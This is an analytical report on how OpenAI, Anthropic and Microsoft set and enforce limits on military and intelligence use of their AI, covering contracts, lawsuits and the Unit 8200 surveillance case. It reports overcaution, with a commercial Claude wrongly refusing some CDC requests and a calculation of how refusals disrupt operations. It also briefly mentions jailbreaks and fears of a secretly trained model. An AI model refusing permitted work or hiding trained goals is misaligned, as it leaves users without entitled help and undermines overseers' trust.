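OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack and can update it to check that nobody crosses the company's red lines. Critics question whether it would use that discretion against a lawful request. Altman told staff at a meeting in March that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would accept them "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. By that account, the safeguard depends on OpenAI's models staying better than those of a less demanding supplier.

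Transformer also objects that the Pentagon could get around the refusals with jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's training. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested. Jailbreaking seems a smaller worry, because an agency that set out to deceive its supplier could do so under any contract, and OpenAI's classifiers might at least catch the attempt.

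The cleared employees may see things that a classifier misses, but part of their job is to make the system useful. The February 27 contract document obtained by The Intercept provides for OpenAI engineers to help government staff use the system, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. An engineer who saw a violation there would have to report the people they were sent to help. They could not take a complaint about classified work to the press, and the government controls their clearance.

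In response to the fear that the law might change, OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so a later, looser law would not loosen the contract. Such a term would be valuable, but the published extracts contain little evidence of it. They give a date only for Directive 3000.09, in the sentence about testing. The clause on human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" only identify the statutes, which Congress has amended many times. Tillipman notes that outsiders cannot tell how the term works without the full agreement.

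Even a perfect freeze would cover only the text of the law, so the government could still change its interpretation. The DIA's position on purchased data, for example, came from a reading of *Carpenter* rather than a new statute.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

Contract documents calling for fewer refusals became public in September 2026. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes one version of the OpenAI contract, numbered P00003. It required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, shows that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003.

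OpenAI says it never agreed to that phrase. Its spokesperson said the document was an early Pentagon draft, and that the Pentagon removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The government's handling of the document makes these denials hard to check. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received were marked as drafts. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard that confirmation. Days afterwards, the lawyer said the document was not final and the correct one would follow, without saying when. No corrected version appears to have been made public. The February 27 contract has a section with the same heading, but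 the government blacked out all of its text.

OpenAI's denial deserves some weight because it is specific and would be easy to disprove, if false, once the signed contract became public. OpenAI also confirms the less disputed part of the story, that the Pentagon proposed the phrase.

The phrase's practical meaning is less certain. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, takes it to mean "little or no safeguards". It could also mean only that the model would refuse less than the public version of ChatGPT, which refuses much that is routine for soldiers. For example, ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. A military model has to refuse less than that to be of much use, and a company could remove many of these refusals and still truthfully say, as OpenAI did in February, that it had not supplied a model with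 its "guardrails off".

### Customers since March

OpenAI has not announced an agreement with an American intelligence agency. The closest it has come is an existing contract with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. Poulson found that OpenAI was providing the command with "AI platform training" for 3.5 million dollars, and that the contract was active when OpenAI said on March 2 that agencies like the NSA would not use its services. The contract does not contradict that statement, because Cyber Command is a military command rather than an intelligence agency. But one officer has traditionally led both Cyber Command and the NSA, and Paul Nakasone, who held both posts, now sits on OpenAI's board. When two organisations work this closely, excluding one based on its formal category protects less than it appears to.

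The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency has a leading role in the government's voluntary programme for testing new models, but the official did not name the companies taking part. Testing gives the agency experience with a model, though it is different from using the model to spy.

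OpenAI's military business has spread beyond the United States. In November it gave NATO access to its most advanced cybersecurity AI, and it helped NATO operators build and deploy AI agents in an exercise (Tucker, 2026, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*). The Pentagon contract binds only the Pentagon and OpenAI, so any limits on NATO's use have to come from separate terms.

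### What Congress might change

Because the law determines what OpenAI's clauses prohibit, Congress could tighten or loosen them without either party amending the contract. Congress has had chances to change the law on purchased data. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying many kinds of personal records that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate never voted on it.

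The quarrel over Anthropic prompted new bills. In March 2026, Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported that Senator Adam Schiff was writing one. Six days later, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act. According to Slotkin's office (2026), it would ban the Pentagon from killing with autonomous weapons unless a human authorises it, and would keep AI out of nuclear launches and spying on Americans. On autonomous weapons, the bill is much closer to OpenAI's announced red line than to OpenAI's contract.

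More bills followed in May and June. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill covered the same three subjects and had no co-sponsors when she announced it, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). It would also require senior approval for certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI, MeriTalk reports. MeriTalk also describes a bill that would use confidential and anonymous channels to protect staff who report misuse of AI. These staff could be the most likely to reveal a breach on a classified network, where the supplier may see little.

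These proposals would become law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. Slotkin expected the Senate Armed Services Committee to include her bill in its first draft, which she took as a sign of bipartisan agreement, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. The committee mostly used a different bill, by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and finished its work on June 10.

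Its text would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute and specify some of what it requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it down, though this would not mean they must approve each strike. The weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The text would also make the directive's review process law and ban using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. But it largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, the Arms Control Association reports.

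By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had cleared only committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). A week later the Center for American Progress, a think tank, was still urging Congress to include robust limits on military AI. According to the House Armed Services Committee's summary, the House committee's draft had its own section on updating policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems, so the final wording could differ a good deal from the Senate's.

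If the Senate text became law, OpenAI's weapons clause would probably cover more than it does now, since the law would require at least some means of human control. The statute would bind the military even if, as the Pentagon might argue, the contract froze the law as it stood in February. The committee's text is less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic bills, so the March amendment would remain the more exact limit on purchased data. The Pentagon and OpenAI can amend that limit again whenever they both agree.

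## Anthropic: two prohibitions kept and the contract lost

Between 2024 and early 2026, Anthropic loosened most of its terms for the military but refused to give up the last two prohibitions, and lost its Pentagon business as a result. Anthropic then sued, which made emails, memoranda and sworn statements from the dispute public, so outsiders can follow this negotiation far more closely than Google's or OpenAI's. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The two sides did not dispute most of the facts in it.

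### The limits that moved

In June 2024, Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis. The restrictions on weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations still applied. In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. By January 2026, the policy those partners had accepted permitted foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had therefore either lifted its restriction on malicious cyber operations for the Pentagon or interpreted it as not covering American attacks.

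Anthropic made further concessions in talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every remaining restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but refused to drop two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

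Anthropic's restrictions eroded gradually but substantially through changes to their text. In 2024 the weapons restriction covered designing or using weapons of any kind. By the end of the talks, Anthropic was defending only a ban on weapons that fire without a human, while the military was using the company's model to help find targets. The surveillance limit had also narrowed to protect only Americans, leaving agencies free to analyse intelligence about everyone else.

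The two surviving prohibitions had been in the Pentagon's version of the policy from the start, so Anthropic did not just label whatever terms remained as red lines. It had treated its other terms as open to exceptions since 2024. A customer that has won several exceptions can reasonably expect another, which may be one reason the refusal surprised the Pentagon.

The restrictions had not worried the department before. Its security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its AI office awarded the company the July 2025 prototype agreement, both while the restrictions were in force. Anthropic's head of public sector work told the court that, outside the talks over restrictions, government customers had only praised Claude's performance.

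### A promise without a monitor

The court found that the usage policy for Pentagon work was "a purely contractual limit". On the commercial version of Claude, safeguards scan for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a much weaker monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores or read the Pentagon's prompts.

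Once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. It can only train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before anyone uses it. If an analyst used Claude to map the movements of everyone in Ohio, Anthropic would not know, and it could not stop the search even if it found out.

During the dispute, Fortune (2026) reported that safeguards built into Claude also enforced the two restrictions. The sworn evidence is more reliable on this point, at least for Claude Gov. Anthropic trains these models to behave well, and they may refuse some requests, but the company did not claim that such refusals could enforce the policy.

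The promise also passed through other companies, including Palantir, whose Maven Smart System grew out of the drone project that Google gave up. Emil Michael, who led the talks for the Pentagon, said the relevant terms were in Anthropic's contract "with our Prime contractor". If an officer broke those terms, Palantir might notice before Anthropic did, but it would have little reason to report its own customer to one of its suppliers.

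### Questions about Venezuela and Iran

In January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro, in an operation that involved Claude through Palantir, according to *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026). An Anthropic employee later asked Palantir what Claude's role had been. A senior Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing any concern.

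Michael appears to have cited the same episode in his case for excluding Anthropic. He wrote that its leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations, although the contract clearly permitted that use. The court could not tell from the record whether the question was about Claude's ability to do the task, the legality of the operation or something else. It found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

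This episode's effect on enforcement matters more than either side's account of the employee's tone. A supplier that cannot see prompts can learn about a possible breach only by asking, and in this case the Pentagon treated a question as evidence of hostility. Other suppliers will notice, and a company could leave its red lines unchanged on paper but stop asking whether the customer respects them. No outsider would see that enforcement had lapsed.

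The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. In early March, Fortune (2026) described AI helping soldiers rapidly identify potential targets, and later that month Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the military was using Claude "extensively" in the war. The reports don't show a breach, because the ban does not cover strikes that a person approves. But neither Anthropic nor outsiders can check how much thought went into the approvals.

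### An exception by telephone

In early December 2025, Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would lead it to refuse Claude's help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. People familiar with the administration's side told Albergotti that Amodei said to contact Anthropic during the attack and check. Michael was outraged. In a court declaration of March 24, 2026, he described a similar exchange at a December 4 meeting and said Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call "in real time" for permission to cross a red line.

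Anthropic says it is "patently false" that Amodei wanted officials to ask permission to intercept missiles. Its spokesman said every draft the company proposed would have let Claude support "missile defense and similar uses". Sources who know the company's view told Albergotti that it had offered a specific exemption for missile defence, and Amodei repeated at a meeting in February that Claude could automate such defences.

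Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. That supports Anthropic, though it doesn't establish what Amodei said in December. Both accounts may be partly true, since Amodei could have offered an exemption for missile defence and also told the Pentagon to call about unforeseen emergencies.

These two offers are very different. A written exemption keeps the ban a rule because the parties agree on the exception before any missile is in the air. An officer using Claude needs to know only whether the task is missile defence. Granting exceptions by telephone turns the ban into case-by-case review. An Anthropic executive would have minutes to decide whether the ban's purpose applied to the attack, knowing only what the caller chose to disclose.

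Such a call would be bad for the Pentagon, because the executive might refuse, hesitate or fail to pick up. It would also weaken the red line, because hardly anyone would refuse while missiles were on their way, and the next caller could cite that first exception. After several such calls, the ban on autonomous weapons would in practice apply only when the Pentagon did not claim urgency.

Michael also rejected the written exemption. In an email quoted in The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026), he told Amodei there was "no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive". He has a point about the technology, since software that steers an interceptor towards a missile could also steer a drone towards a truck. But the Pentagon itself draws a similar distinction when it exempts some defensive systems from senior review.

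The words "and similar uses" are a more serious weakness in Anthropic's offer. Shooting down a drone is similar to shooting down a missile, destroying the drone's launcher is similar to shooting down the drone, and attacking a depot full of launchers is similar to destroying one. A list of permitted systems would have been safer for the company, although the Pentagon would have had to ask Anthropic to add each new system it bought.

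### From "not workable" to "very close"

The released emails run from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) reports that the talks lost several weeks over the holidays, partly because Amodei was ill. When Michael wrote again on January 14, hoping to hear about Amodei's "revised POV", Hegseth had already ordered "any lawful use" language into every AI contract, which left Michael much less room to negotiate.

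Amodei replied the next day and explained in detail the limits he wanted. He argued that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and where they fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Michael found the proposed guardrails "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles". He asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of all lawful uses.

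Amodei was concerned that a promise to obey the law would still let agencies analyse data they had bought about Americans. In a February 15 email to Michael, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), he wrote that "some of our intent may have gotten lost" in the exchange of legal language. Later that month he objected that the Pentagon's latest draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

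Both sides also argued in public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei's statements made it harder for Anthropic to retreat, because employees and customers would notice. They also embarrassed the Pentagon, and Michael later counted them against the company.

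Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He then gave Anthropic until 5 pm on Friday, February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and everyone who worked with the department. Or Hegseth might force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

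These threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as too dangerous to use and the other treated it as essential. But they worked well together as pressure, because if Anthropic held out, it might lose the customer and still have to supply the model without its limits.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access requested. At 3:47 pm the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. About an hour later, Hegseth directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

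Yet the negotiations continued. On March 2 Michael signed a four-page memorandum calling Anthropic a "hostile party" and an unacceptable threat to national security, and on March 3 Hegseth made the formal designation. On the morning of March 4, after reviewing Anthropic's last draft with the Pentagon's lawyers, Michael sent Amodei updated contract language. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time.

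The same day, according to The Decoder, The Information published a memo in which Amodei told more than 2,000 employees that OpenAI's rival agreement was "safety theater". Amodei soon apologised for the memo and described recent talks with the Pentagon as productive. Michael replied on X that there was no active negotiation (Fortune, 2026). The leak may have ended the talks, but that isn't clear from the record.

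Anthropic's case also does not show whether its red lines would have survived a deal. Axios reported that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed the two sides had been very close to wording that should have satisfied both. According to the same report, Hegseth's bottom line was "all lawful uses". The final text might have contained real prohibitions, or it might have resembled OpenAI's first contract, with red lines announced in public and limits defined by existing law. Anthropic held firm against an ultimatum, which is strong evidence of its resolve but weaker evidence of what contract wording its lawyers would have accepted.

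### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic under two statutes. The older one, Section 3252 of Title 10, dates from 2010, when Congress feared that foreign suppliers might hide malicious code in military systems. The newer one, Section 4713 of Title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, which reached opposite results.

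| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" who may sabotage or manipulate the technology |
| Court | Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | August 27, 2026, for Anthropic | September 25, 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| What followed | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13 |

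Lin found that the government had broken the law in several ways. The Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but it had punished Anthropic for criticising the government, which violated the First Amendment. It had also given the company no chance to respond before punishing it, which violated the Fifth. Section 3252 concerned covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. Lin wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on a clause.

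The Pentagon also followed poor procedure. Its own regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment while negotiating the contract. According to The Next Web, his financial disclosures also showed that he held stock in xAI, an Anthropic competitor. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he discussed none in his letters. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

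The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from early on. In April it refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the case continued, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In June the Pentagon reviewed and reaffirmed the designation (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

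In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department "had ample support" for treating Claude's continued integration into its systems as a national security risk under the act (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority also found that Hegseth had acted constitutionally, because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job. The courts disagreed partly because the 2018 act has broader wording, and partly because they differed over how closely judges should scrutinize a claim of national security.

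Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the act's definition of a supply chain risk. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The full court had not ruled on the rehearing petition by mid-November.

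The government had already appealed Lin's March preliminary injunction, and the Ninth Circuit paused that appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the August decision too.

If both rulings stand, civilian agencies may buy from Anthropic and defence contractors may use Claude for other customers, but the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them. The larger effect may be on other suppliers. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the conduct that can make a company a supply chain risk. A supplier considering a red line now has to consider that it could lose more than the contract in question.

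Anthropic told the California court that it estimated the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of 2 billion dollars would be ten times the 200-million-dollar ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company about the measures, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

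The March injunction prevented much of this, so the estimate was never tested. But Anthropic could not have known that a court would intervene when it refused on February 26.

### The phase-out and Mythos

In the first week of March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all Pentagon systems within 180 days, or by early September. Replacing the model took longer because so many other products contained it. Vincent later reported that the Pentagon was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October. The status of the contracts is less clear. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse states that the department cancelled them, while the government's lawyers argued in California that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended.

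During the phase-out, the Pentagon relied on a supplier it had called hostile. Anthropic pointed out in court that the department was requiring it to provide Claude for up to six more months while forbidding contractors to use the model. It was strange to use Claude in a war if Michael believed that Anthropic might disable it in the middle of a battle, even though he could answer that removing a risky component takes time, as it does with foreign telecoms equipment.

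Other parts of the government were meanwhile trying to get Anthropic's next model. On April 7 the company announced Mythos, offered it first for defensive cybersecurity, and gave government partners access. Ten days later Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. According to news reports cited in the court record, NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying the model. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so one part of the department was apparently adopting Anthropic's new model while the rest was removing the company.

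In June the administration and Anthropic clashed again over access to the company's models. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the crackdown to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. By the start of July, Anthropic and the administration were close to a settlement.

Anthropic could bear the consequences of refusing partly because its product was so good. Some federal officials told Axios in March that the company was a big reason the United States was 6 to 12 months ahead of China in using AI for defence. A lab with an average model would have had the same legal rights but far less reason to expect the government to return as a customer. Anthropic's red lines would also be harder to keep if a competitor that set fewer conditions caught up.

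### A private veto

The best case against Anthropic starts with reliability in a crisis, because a commander has to know before an operation whether a tool will work. Suppose a system sends 200 requests to a model during an operation and the model refuses one request in a hundred. The chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, so a refusal rate that an office worker would barely notice could interrupt most operations.

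The worry has some basis. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Nobody suggested the refusals were malicious, but a soldier can't wait for a fix. A Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

The second part of the case is the democratic argument behind the "any lawful use" clause. Hegseth put it harshly, accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operational decisions. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, reads the D.C. Circuit as accepting Hegseth's central point, that the Pentagon need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

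That point is hard to dispute as a reason to buy from another supplier. Anthropic did not dispute it, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. But the point does not justify punishing Anthropic after it had offered that help.

Anthropic denies that it ever had a veto. It says it cannot see what the Pentagon does with Claude or switch the model off. Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit its technology "in an ad hoc manner". He also, in effect, compared the weapons limit to a manufacturer's warning. An aircraft maker can state the maximum load its wings can bear without claiming to command the air force.

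This defence was very effective in court. The government had first argued that Anthropic might disable or change Claude during an operation, but it dropped that claim once the evidence showed that the company had no such access. But without that access, Anthropic also cannot stop an operation that crosses its red lines. Its prohibitions depended entirely on the Pentagon's willingness to keep a promise, and Anthropic had to demonstrate this in public to show that it was not dangerous.

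The government then raised a different concern, that Anthropic might secretly train a future model to follow its own "moral and policy judgments". Michael had warned on a podcast that a developer could "poison the model". The D.C. Circuit judges took such concerns seriously at the hearing, where Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

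This argument is better than the first one, because Anthropic openly trains its models to have values, and testing may not reveal everything a model has learned. But it applies to every developer of large models. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new version with realistic tasks and had offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate. She added that if the danger was hidden training, Anthropic could not have removed it by accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27.

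The argument is a problem for red lines in general, because it also makes trained refusals suspect. If a customer regards any training to refuse as potential sabotage, the supplier has to disclose every refusal in advance, and the customer can then ask the supplier to remove them one by one.

### "Not yet" and "never"

Anthropic defends its two prohibitions on different grounds. Its objection to autonomous weapons is mainly about reliability. In its February 26 statement, Anthropic called today's most advanced AI systems "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons and offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve them. It added that such weapons need proper guardrails, which do not exist yet.

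A ban on these grounds lasts only as long as the defects do. If human crews wrongly identified 2 targets in 100 and a future Claude wrongly identified 1 in 100 in realistic tests, reliability would become an argument for using Claude. Congress may also supply some of the guardrails if it passes the Senate's draft rules on autonomous weapons. Anthropic could then drop its ban without changing any of its views.

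The limit is therefore closer to a temporary ban than a permanent one, although the term "red line" suggests permanence. Someone would still have to judge when the model had become reliable enough. Anthropic would be assessing its own product with a large contract at stake, while leaving the decision to the Pentagon would let the customer decide when the prohibition ended. Anthropic could make the ban much harder to weaken by publishing the test that would end it before anyone offered the company money to reconsider. The test would need to specify the error rate, the conditions and who would check the results.

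The objection to mass surveillance rests mostly on principle. Amodei argues that AI can undermine democratic values in a narrow set of cases, and that it can combine harmless-looking pieces of public data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Better models make this problem worse because they draw more from the same data at a lower cost, so technical progress strengthens the case for this prohibition even as it weakens the case for the other.

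Even so, the surveillance limit rests partly on conditions that could change. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, a defect the company could repair. And it told the Pentagon that AI enables forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". In an interview published by The Singju Post (2026), Amodei called on Congress to write the missing rules. If Congress allowed bulk analysis of Americans' data under court supervision, Anthropic would have to decide whether it had objected to the surveillance or only to the absence of a law.

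## Microsoft: surveillance terms enforced against an Israeli military unit

In September 2025, Microsoft cut an Israeli military unit off from some of its cloud and AI services after finding signs that the unit had used them for mass surveillance. The unit had been using the services for about three years, and Microsoft acted only after journalists published details of what the unit was storing. Microsoft kept most of its contracts with Israel's Ministry of Defense, whereas Anthropic lost its Pentagon business over a similar limit five months later.

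### A population's phone calls

Unit 8200 is Israel's main signals intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the American NSA. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that the unit kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The reporters had interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian had obtained internal Microsoft documents.

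According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200's own servers could hold the calls of only tens of thousands of people, all of whom the unit considered suspects. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit to build a separate area within Azure, where the unit hoped to store "a million calls an hour". By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, or about 200 million hours of audio, with smaller amounts stored in Ireland and Israel. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this data belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of other army units also bought cloud services from Microsoft.

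Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, it found an excuse in the recordings. Several sources insisted that the system had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives.

Microsoft said that it had not known about the surveillance, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes. Its internal documents show that the unit planned to move up to 70 per cent of its data to Azure, including top secret material, and that Microsoft expected to earn hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. The documents don't prove that anyone at headquarters knew what the data was. According to one intelligence source, executives at the Israeli subsidiary had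 stronger hints, because the unit told them it had run out of server space for audio files.

### A review that found nothing

Microsoft had already investigated once, after the Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had soared since the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, and that the army used Azure to compile information from mass surveillance (SecurityWeek, *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*). Microsoft hired an outside firm to help with its internal review, and the reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read company documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms or used its technology to harm people.

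The company acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other providers' clouds. That does not explain the mistake, because these recordings were in Microsoft's own data centres. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* offers a better explanation, which is that "those who knew most told the least". Some of the Microsoft employees on the project had served in Unit 8200.

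On August 15, nine days after the Guardian's article, Microsoft said the article had raised "additional and precise allegations" and announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. Within six weeks, the reviewers had found evidence supporting parts of the article.

### What the terms prohibited

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), based the decision on the principle that "we do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians". He said the company's standard terms of service prohibited this, but he did not cite a clause. The Acceptable Use Policy in Microsoft's product terms, which covers storage, does not mention surveillance, though it forbids customers to break the law or "to violate the rights of others". A separate code of conduct for Microsoft's AI services prohibits unlawful surveillance and any "ongoing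 surveillance" of a person without valid consent, but it does not apply to plain storage.

The clause about the rights of others is a standard, because somebody has to decide which rights people have and what violates them. The Israeli military maintained that it operated in accordance with international law. The consent clause is much closer to a rule. It has no exception for governments, so taken literally it would stop an agency from using Microsoft's AI to track even one known bomber without the bomber's consent. A company that sells AI services to a defence ministry is unlikely to apply it that strictly.

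The words "mass" and "facilitate" in Smith's principle are as open to argument as the terms in Anthropic's and OpenAI's red lines, but this case hardly tested them. If the 200 million hours were all recorded calls, they would come to about 36 hours for each of the roughly 5.5 million Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The unit's older store of calls from tens of thousands of suspects would have been a much harder case.

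Microsoft also interpreted its terms strictly, finding a ban on mass surveillance in a storage policy that never uses the phrase. In 2018, Google had similarly treated Project Maven as too close to its weapons ban. Both companies adopted these readings under intense public criticism, so the readings are weak evidence of how either would interpret the same words in private.

### Evidence from invoices and emails

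Neither Microsoft nor Covington looked at the stored files. Smith said the company does not access customers' content in this kind of investigation because of a privacy commitment, not a technical barrier. That commitment makes commercial sense, since banks and hospitals would not want to rent storage from a company that reads their files. But it also means that a customer can store data that Microsoft's terms prohibit without Microsoft seeing it.

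The reviewers instead examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages, and found evidence about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. This evidence seemed to contradict the Israeli military's statement, made after the Guardian's article, that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data. However, financial records cannot prove that stored files contain phone calls. Microsoft would not inspect the ministry's data, but according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms, and Covington's factual findings did not change.

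Microsoft could have written a rule that relied on facts it could see. For example, it could have required intelligence customers to declare the type and source of any data above 1,000 terabytes. Its billing department could then have noticed an undeclared store from its size, without opening any files. The customer could still have lied, but only in writing, and employees who knew the truth would have had a specific false statement to report.

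Most of the project's records must already have existed when the first review cleared the ministry in May. By September, the reviewers also knew from the Guardian's article which unit to investigate, where its data was stored and what the data probably contained. Smith thanked the newspaper and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

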